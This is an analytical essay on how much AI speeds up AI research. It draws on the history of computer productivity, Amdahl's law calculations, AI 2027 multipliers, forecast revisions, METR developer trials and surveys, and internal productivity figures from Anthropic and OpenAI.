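The economist Robert Gordon argued in 1999 that the productivity revival was almost entirely confined to computer manufacturing. As Oliner and Sichel describe his argument, he first removed what he took to be the temporary effect of an economic boom, along with changes in how statisticians measured prices. That left an underlying acceleration of about 0.3 percentage points a year. Using revised figures, he put labour productivity growth in computer making at 25.1% a year before late 1995 and 35.1% afterwards, and its share of output at 0.9% and 1.5%.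 The industry's extra contribution was therefore:

(0.015 × 35.1) − (0.009 × 25.1) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

On Gordon's original estimate of the acceleration, this left nothing for the rest of the economy. But the revised data also raised the underlying acceleration to about 0.5 points, so his claim that computer makers accounted for all of it was no longer true. The remaining disagreement was mostly about the business cycle. Oliner and Sichel set out to explain the actual increase of about one point and did not try to remove temporary effects, which they thought would be very difficult to do in the middle of an expansion.

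Jorgenson and Stiroh partly supported Gordon. They traced much of the gain in TFP to the industries that made information technology and found little sign that the gain had spread to the industries that used the technology most heavily. Finance and other services had bought many computers, but their productivity still lagged. By contrast, Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP growth had doubled outside computers and chips, though from a low base and during a boom. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* later described an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially to the revival.

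The revival seems to have been more than a temporary boom. American labour productivity grew 2.7% a year from 2000 to 2007, faster than in the 1990s, even though the direct contributions from making and using information technology had declined. Firms may finally have been learning to organise their work around computers they already owned. That would fit a common pattern with new technologies, but the timing alone does not prove that computers were responsible.

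### Unmeasured investment and the J-curve

Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* summarises the productivity J-curve, a theory by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson of why such gains might come late. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to retrain staff, write software and redesign how people work. Statistics count what firms spend on this but miss much of what it creates.

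Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing one unit of goods a year. For one year, ten of them stop producing goods and redesign the firm's processes instead. Measured output falls to 90 with the same number of workers, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. The next year all 100 work in production, and the better processes raise output to 105. Productivity now appears to jump by 17%. Measured productivity was too low during the redesign, and its growth was too high afterward, because the statistics never counted the new processes as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises in the shape of a J.

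The three economists see the same pattern in earlier technologies. The steam technologies behind America's industrial revolution took nearly 50 years to raise measured productivity, and with computers, about 25 years of slow growth came before the decade of faster growth that began in 1995. Triplett had earlier warned against a similar comparison between computers and electricity. Electric power was expensive at first, so factories beside rivers kept using water power for decades, whereas computing became cheap so quickly that firms soon threw out their old calculating machines. Waiting for prices to fall therefore explains much of electricity's delay but little of the delay with computers, so reorganisation is the more plausible cause of the computer delay.

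The J-curve is a reason to expect measured productivity to lag behind the real progress ordinary firms make with AI, but the estimated effect was small. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that unmeasured investment in AI may have amounted to 0.55% of American output in 2017. If it had built up from nothing since 2010, it would have lowered measured growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Spending on AI has since grown enormously, so the effect could be much larger now. But flat measured productivity is consistent with both a J-curve and a technology that does not help much, and only later growth can show which explanation was right.

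### Fast progress that did not run away

The computer industry's history supports the labs-first view by showing that one industry can boom for two decades while national growth stays slow. But it also suggests that a technology that helps improve itself is not enough for runaway growth. Engineers have long used computers to design chips for better computers, which then helped design the next generation, and runaway growth did not follow.

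Nordhaus estimates that the annual fall in the cost of computation slowed for three decades, sped up sharply after 1985 and then slowed slightly, so there was no runaway acceleration. The most dramatic change came around 1945, when engineers moved from mechanical to electronic machines. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had performed perhaps ten times better than a skilled clerk. A new method can evidently cause a large and lasting jump in the pace of progress, but computers did not invent this one.

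Keeping up the pace also took a steadily growing number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Better design tools presumably made each engineer more capable, but the remaining problems grew in difficulty faster than the tools improved.

Even very rapid progress had modest effects outside the industry. Nordhaus thinks the value of an additional calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost. People used expensive computing for their most valuable problems first, then found less and less valuable uses as it became cheaper. Triplett, for example, recalls taking his punched cards to the computer centre as a graduate student and waiting for the computer, while the one he later had on his desk sat idle until he needed it. When the boom finally showed up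 in national figures, it helped raise labour productivity growth by about one percentage point a year, which was a major economic event but far short of an industrial revolution in a few years.

### Where the comparison with AI research breaks down

Computers took over calculation, but people still had to think of new designs, choose among them and work out why some failed. AI might eventually do those jobs too. The additional researchers that Bloom and colleagues found necessary could then be copies of an AI system, limited in number by computing power rather than hiring.

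If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it rises about a millionfold in four decades. Chip companies kept progress going with a far smaller increase in researchers. If their research workforce had grown in proportion to computing power, chips might have improved much faster, at least until limits on factories and experiments slowed progress. The history of chips is therefore good evidence that research gets harder, but weaker evidence about what happens when the product can also do the research. For AI, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort and on how many experiments the work needs.

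The cycle of improvement should also be faster in AI software than in chips, because a better training method needs no new factory, although labs still depend on chip makers for computing power.

The computer boom was also easier for outsiders to see than a similar boom inside AI labs would be. In 1985 BEA introduced a price index that adjusted for improvements in computers' speed and memory, so more powerful machines counted as more output. BEA has no comparable index for the research that labs do for themselves, which it values largely by cost. Researchers in the 1980s could find the computer boom in industry figures, but such figures may not show a boom in AI research.

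But a boom in AI is unlikely to stay hidden for as long. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI services already have roughly the weight in the economy that chip making had in the early 1990s. Chip making's weight took about two decades to triple, while spending on AI computing more than doubled in 2025.

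## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

AI can make a lab's programmers ten times faster without making the lab's models improve ten times as fast. Claims about AI's effect on research may refer to any of four quantities, which people often confuse.

Task uplift is how many times faster someone does a particular task with AI, such as writing the code for an experiment. The speed-up of the whole job is how many times as much work a researcher gets done in a week with AI, including the tasks AI does not help with. The AI research progress multiplier is how many times faster a lab's software (its training methods, data and code) improves with AI's help than without it, given the same computing power. The speed-up of overall AI progress also counts the gains from training models with more computing power, and writing code faster does not bring those gains sooner.

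### One case worked through

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job goes when only part of it speeds up:

speed-up of the job = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of time that the part took before AI, and s is the task uplift. Suppose coding takes 40% of a researcher's time and becomes 10 times faster. In a 40-hour week, 16 hours of coding shrink to 1.6, while the other 24 hours stay the same:

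1 / (0.6 + 0.4/10) ≈ 1.56

Research also needs experiments, and faster researchers do not have more computing power to run them. Suppose that software progress depends on labour raised to the power of one third. (In an estimate cited by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models.) The AI research progress multiplier is then:

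1.56^(1/3) ≈ 1.16

Finally, suppose that better software accounts for half of AI progress, and that growth in computing power supplies the other half at an unchanged pace:

0.5 × 1.16 + 0.5 × 1 ≈ 1.08

Coding that is ten times faster therefore speeds up AI progress by only 8%, so a year's progress takes about eleven months. All the inputs are illustrations, not measurements. The table shows what happens when each of them doubles:

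| Change to the example | Whole job | Software progress | Overall AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| Coding becomes 20 times faster | 1.61 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| AI speeds up 80% of the job | 3.57 | 1.53 | 1.26 |
| Labour has an exponent of two thirds | 1.56 | 1.35 | 1.17 |
| Software accounts for all AI progress | 1.56 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| All four changes | 4.17 | 2.59 | 2.59 |

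Making coding even faster has almost no effect, because coding already takes so little of the researcher's time. The share of the job that AI speeds up matters most. On these assumptions, an AI that became useful for choosing experiments and interpreting results would speed up research more than another large improvement in coding speed.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Amdahl's law assumes people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they usually do more of whatever AI speeds up. A researcher might run extra checks or build tools that would not have been worth a week of coding before. Suppose that after adopting AI she still spends 40% of her time on coding and gets ten times as much done per hour of it. Without AI, all her work would take 0.6 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 times as long. But she would not have chosen to do all of it without AI, so 4.6 overstates her gain, while 1.56 understates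 it because it assumes she never changes what she does. The same two inputs can give very different estimates, depending on whether the 40% describes her time before or after AI.

Epoch AI's estimates of the time AI saves engineers working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have the same problem. Epoch treats them as an upper bound because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. The *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes another difficulty. Many developers now run several AI agents at once. If an engineer starts four agents, and each spends an hour on a task that would have taken her an hour, each task takes as long as before, but she finishes four in that hour instead of one.

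AI may also change the quality of research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to *AI 2027*, describes a hypothetical AI that is worse than people at carrying out experiments but far better at choosing them. Even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster, the pace of progress could more than double because the experiments would be much more useful. Quality could also fall if, for example, researchers accept code or analysis they have not checked properly.

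The exponent of one third is an assumption about how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. It implies that more labour always helps, so researchers who worked 100 times faster would make software progress 4.6 times as fast. If labour is instead a poorer substitute for experiments, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and the same starting weights, the same speed-up would give a multiplier of 1.49, and no amount of extra labour could raise it above 1.5. In the worked case, where the job goes 1.56 times faster, the two assumptions give nearly the same multiplier, 1.16 and 1.14. Modest speed-ups are therefore weak evidence of how much full automation would achieve. Cunningham and colleagues report that one attempt to measure how well labour and experimental compute replace each other was inconclusive.

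AI might also improve only some of the algorithms a lab uses. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where training requires two processes, each initially using half of the compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. The arithmetic is the same as in Amdahl's law, but the bottleneck here is an algorithm instead of a researcher's time.

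### The multipliers in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland define their multiplier by asking how many weeks of progress without AI would equal one week with it, if the lab could not use much more computing power. The comparison excludes help from any AI system made after 2024. They assign a multiplier to each of four milestones and use it to turn years of human research into months:

| Milestone | Date in *AI 2027* | Multiplier | Time to next milestone, humans only | Time to next milestone, with AI |
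| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder: does the best coder's work, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, but faster and cheaply | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
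| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

The times are median forecasts that assume a superhuman coder in March 2027 and no growth in training compute. (Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher.) The multiplier rises between milestones. At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of research would take nine months, but the forecast is about four months because the multiplier climbs towards 250. Their 80% interval for the 19-year figure is very wide, from 2.3 to 380 years.

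Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100-fold. In the worked case above, that would give a multiplier of only about 1.2. They get 5 because they expect abundant coding to change how a lab uses its computing power. Teams normally write code while other teams use the chips. If code took almost no time to write, a lab could give all its chips to the most important project for a while, which they think would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Researchers could also find ways to run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), waste less computing power on bugs and failed runs (1.2 to 2), and test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). They allow for a small loss because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. Multiplying these guesses gives 5.8, which they lower to 5 after considering what the list might miss.

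The same method gives a multiplier of 417 for a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high, so they used informal polls instead. They first considered a lab where everyone worked 30 times faster with the same chips. The polls asked how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of their computing power. After adjusting for the heavier use of computing at frontier labs, they estimated that progress would be about 7 times faster. This is equivalent to giving labour an exponent of about 0.57. With an exponent of one third, progress would be about 3 times faster.

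They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher. After subtracting an amount for the lack of diversity, they got 26. They chose the factor of 2.5 by halving the effect reported by eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Kokotajlo and Lifland based another estimate on a March 2024 survey of five current or former staff at frontier labs. Respondents estimated how fast AI progress would be if each lab employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 for researcher quality, and got 24 times the current pace.

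They were surprised that the two estimates agreed so closely. But both include the same factor of 2.5, and the first also depends on several of their own guesses, so the agreement adds less support than it seems to. The multipliers for the last two milestones are even more speculative. Kokotajlo and Lifland get 250 by assuming that AI can surpass the best human researchers by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best, and they get 2,000 by extending that reasoning.

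### Criticisms and replies

Some critics argue from Amdahl's law that if a task such as collecting data from people takes 10% of researchers' time and AI cannot speed it up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that researchers could use AI-generated data instead, and that choosing better experiments would speed up progress however long the other tasks take. They are right that time shares do not set an absolute limit. But their reply depends on AI having better judgement than people, so it offers little support for the multiplier of 5, which applies to a system that is superhuman at coding but may still choose experiments poorly.

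Other critics think computing power matters far more than researchers' skill. In reply, Kokotajlo and Lifland point to the very high pay of top researchers, which labs would hardly offer if talent made no difference. They also cite their own small survey, in which respondents thought that a lab staffed entirely by people as good as its best would progress about six times as fast as one staffed by median researchers with the same chips. But respondents had to imagine a kind of lab that has never existed, and their estimate is little evidence about the effect of abilities beyond the human range.

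Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* examines what a 2,500-fold speed-up would take. A lab could achieve it by choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment. The lab would need all four improvements, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement.

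Kokotajlo and Lifland's evidence gives another reason for caution about multiplying separate gains. When the five lab employees estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct estimate of the total. Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same kind of multiplication to reach their multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder. They acknowledge that 5 may be too high, since the method gave an implausible result for a superhuman researcher, and they call the figure "just a guess".

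### The later model and its updates

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, has a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can fully automate coding. It treats coding separately from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It also assumes that compute for experiments is limited, so each further improvement in coding helps less. It renames the AI research progress multiplier "AI software R&D uplift".

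With Lifland's median estimates, the expected date of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI would speed up research before that milestone. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast indefinitely, even though improvements become harder to find. The old model also overestimated the speedup from systems between today's AI and a superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error. Including experimental compute in the model added about a year, and slower expected growth in labs' staff and computing power added about another. The last year came mostly from new estimates of how AI's coding ability develops.

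The AI Futures Project reports that these modelling changes moved its forecast more than new evidence about AI did. Several of the changes concerned limits that critics of the original multipliers had emphasised, so those critics were partly right. The size of the revision also shows how much a forecast can depend on assumptions about how far faster tasks speed up overall progress, even when forecasters agree about what AI can currently do.

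The dates then began to move earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. A lab reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update also revised the estimate of how much AI was already helping with coding, but treated this as a minor change.

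In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead, added estimates of coding uplift and AI revenue to the model as further ways to predict when labs will fully automate coding. The model had relied mainly on METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. Kokotajlo had said in December that a regular series of good coding uplift studies would be a much better guide, but that none existed.

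Amdahl's law helps explain how the AI Futures Project uses uplift in its model. If AI did half of all coding instantly, coding would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Uplift can therefore rise slowly for years and then steeply as AI takes over the last tasks. In the model, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows roughly exponentially at first, and faster than that as full automation approaches. Using uplift ties the forecast more closely to what AI does for programmers, but it also makes the forecast depend on uplift estimates, which are easy to inflate.

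On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but disagrees with the group about how far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many forecasters are belatedly accepting what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about the pace of work inside the two companies.

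## Measured research speed-up inside frontier labs

Evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's research is indirect, because nobody can run the same lab with and without AI and compare how fast its models improve. It comes from trials with programmers outside the labs, surveys of technical staff, and counts of code and agent activity that the labs choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the dependence on "patchy, voluntary" company disclosures.

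### Controlled trials

METR ran the best-controlled experiments, though with open-source programmers instead of lab staff. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks on their projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' mistaken belief is still a good reason for caution about any survey in which people estimate their own gains.

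METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI seemed to help, though the results for returning and new developers were both consistent with a small slowdown. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers from the original trial (the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

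Both estimates are probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who joined, 30–50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

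In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for larger gains among the tasks that developers did submit to the trial. The speed-up was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. These gains are modest even where one would expect large ones, but they don't cover the twenty-hour tasks that nobody submitted. METR regards the data as very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

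The trials are even weaker evidence about labs. Lab staff can use new models before release, and many have more practice with agents than the average open-source developer, so their gains on individual tasks are likely to be larger than those METR measured.

### What technical staff report

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 71 of them researchers, about how AI affected their work. METR asked separately about speed and value, because researchers may use AI to quickly build things that hardly matter to the project, such as interactive dashboards. To measure value, for example, METR asked how many copies of the respondent a team would need to hire if the copies had no access to AI.

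The median reported speed-up was 3 times. Three differently worded questions about value had median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. On one of those questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

Even the value figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be keener on AI than the rest. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two of the value questions should also have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not, so some respondents were probably guessing.

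Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the poll, which also appears in the model's system card (the document in which a lab describes a model's abilities and risks).

Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Its poll asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude the dashboards. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys instead estimate how long their current tasks would take without AI. If so, Anthropic's figure of 4 should be compared with the 3 that METR's respondents gave for speed, and the two surveys disagree much less than they seem to.

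In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The March poll was much larger than the surveys of fewer than 20 people in Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but a larger sample does not help if most respondents make the same mistake.

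### How much more code Anthropic produces

Counts of AI-written code do not depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, claimed a similar share for his company in April, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

Such shares depend heavily on what one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and put the share of merged code nearer 50%. The share came closer to 90% only when it included code such as scripts that someone runs once and discards. Anthropic's 80% figure counts only merged code, so Claude's share probably did rise a great deal, but that doesn't show how much time anyone saved.

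In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies for a researcher's whole output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the two kinds of work combine as follows:

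gain in total output = (gain in code)^½ × (gain in other work)^½ = 8^½ × 1 ≈ 2.8

The answer stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can replace other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If extra code is of little use, researchers will have moved time from coding to other work, so AI must have made coding far faster for them to produce 8 times as much code, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. If extra code is very useful, they will have spent more time coding, so a smaller coding speed-up explains the same rise.

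The result is more sensitive to assumptions about the code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, its real output of code is about 4.4 times what it was. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate of the researcher's speed-up falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

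Some of the extra code may also be of little use. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were clearly useful, but Anthropic says they would not have been made otherwise, so they did not save four years of an engineer's time.

After weighing these problems, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone multiply the output of Anthropic's researchers by about 2.5. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and Claude checked his mathematics but no human besides Kwa did. The estimate could also be too low. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, an estimate of 2.8 would rise to 3.2.

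OpenAI develops Codex in public, which lets outsiders inspect one lab codebase. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long each accepted change by 41 core contributors would have taken without AI. By these estimates, about 1% of the contributors' working days in the last quarter of 2025 produced changes that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. The share rose to 8% by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's code figures also rose fastest in 2026. Yet about three quarters of the Codex contributors' working days still produced less than 12 hours' worth of such work, even on a measure that overstates the time saved, so an eightfold gain in valuable output does not look typical there.

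### Agents and experiments at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers more of the research process. In September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. An hour of an agent's running time need not produce as much as an hour of a researcher's work, so the ratio does not show that the workforce had in effect quadrupled. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

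In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the data began in January 2025. This is a closer measure of research progress than lines of code, and it rose along with the use of agents. But OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, and researchers would have run more experiments as a result even without agents. OpenAI does not separate the effect of agents from the effect of computing power.

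Agents' success rate also rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Over the last six months, though, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A single correction may take only a few minutes, so delegating these tasks could still save most of a day. But someone has to follow the work closely enough to notice when it goes wrong, which limits how many agents one researcher can usefully direct.

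The success rates may be too high. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Exploratory research often has no clear outcome, so the remaining tasks are probably more routine.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring of running experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. Attendance fell at some teams' regular sessions for helping colleagues with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have thus taken over some of the work between writing code and getting a result, where delays can hold up research just as much as slow coding, but people still decide what to pursue.

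### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure whether Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, in 51% of comparisons, and the one from Mythos Preview in 64%.

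The 64% does not mean that Claude usually has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the staff had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose researchers go astray at one decision in ten, and the two sets of moments are typical:

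0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20% ≈ 24%

Claude would then propose the better step about a quarter of the time. That could still help a researcher who can recognise a good suggestion, but it is far from replacing one. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models were tested on the same moments, though the judge was a model from the same family.

Claude does much better when someone else has set the goal. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible. Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the result depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so it does not imply a 52-fold gain in real training.

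Anthropic gave agents a more open-ended project with a similarly clear target. They had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, a standard problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

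### How much of the work Claude leads

Code and experiments are only parts of AI research, but they can get too much attention because they are easy to count. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore lists more than 60 research tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments and systems, building code and datasets, running them, analysing the results, and communicating. Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automated it. They call the ratings quite subjective, and did not have access to the labs' internal records.

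Anthropic does have such records, and in September 2026 it used Epoch AI's scale to build the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The table sets out the scale beside the index's results for August:

| Level | Role of AI | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | None |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises and approves | 26% |
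| 3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | About two thirds |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of it | Levels 0 to 2 together: under 10% |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | |
| 0, not used | Adds nothing | |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share at level 4 was below 1% in February. Anthropic built the index by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouping them under 542 headings, some broader than others. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

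Having Claude grade Claude's contribution is a weakness. A model might give AI too much credit, or might miss human work that left no written record, such as a conversation that settled which experiment to run. Either error would raise the index. Using two separate copies does not remove the problem if both tend to make the same errors.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how suddenly things changed. If AI was already doing most of a task in February under close direction, a small improvement in reliability could let the person supervise less closely, and the whole task would move from level 3 to level 4. When many tasks are near that boundary, gradual improvement can produce a large jump in the percentage.

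*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary, calls the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The result is good evidence that Anthropic is handing over more of its work, but the index records who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Suppose the 26% is a share of researchers' time, this work now takes them no time, and AI helps with nothing else. By Amdahl's law, they would get their whole job done only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it does not lead.

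### Why Anthropic's progress has not doubled

Anthropic does not believe that AI has doubled its pace of progress, although these figures might suggest that it is advancing several times as fast as it would without AI. In April 2026, in a passage of the Mythos Preview system card that Kwa quotes, the company described the acceleration as "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI progress due to AI, and said the gains were mainly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast.

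Most of the apparent conflict disappears once the figures refer to the same thing. A gain in researchers' output raises software progress by a smaller factor, which the worked example in the previous section calculated with an exponent of one third. Kwa uses a figure of 0.55 from Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who studies AI progress. The table applies both:

| Gain in a researcher's whole output | Software progress, exponent ⅓ | Software progress, exponent 0.55 |
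| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 (low end of METR's survey) | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 2 (high end of METR's survey) | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's estimate for Anthropic) | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll) | 1.59 | 2.14 |

The same company could therefore produce eight times the code and 2.5 times the research output, yet make less than twice the progress. Only the staff poll combined with the higher exponent conflicts with Anthropic's finding. Either the staff overestimated their gains, as Anthropic expects, or extra labour helps less than Greenblatt thinks.

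Anthropic's "overall pace" may also include the gains from training with more computing power. If those gains account for half of all progress, software would have to improve 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. With an exponent of 0.55, that would require researchers to become more than 7 times as productive. The company could then be far from a doubling even if its staff were right about their fourfold gain.

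Nobody outside Anthropic can check which meaning applies, because the company has not published how it reached its estimate. Anthropic also has conflicting incentives. Large gains impress investors and customers, but the company treats a doubling as a threshold in assessing risk, so it has a reason to prefer an estimate below that. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish more direct evidence, including how fast their internal algorithmic efficiency is growing and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

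A lab can also speed up a great deal without reaching the threshold. At 1.7 times the normal pace, it would make a year's progress in about seven months. Kwa calculates that, with Greenblatt's exponent, software progress doubles only when researchers produce about 3.5 times as much, which he thinks would require AI to do more than 90% of the coding. Writing in July 2026, he guessed that this could happen within a year or so. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly criticizes Anthropic's February risk report, which covered models only up to Opus 4.6, for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could do all of it.

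## Hiring, pay and compute spending as evidence

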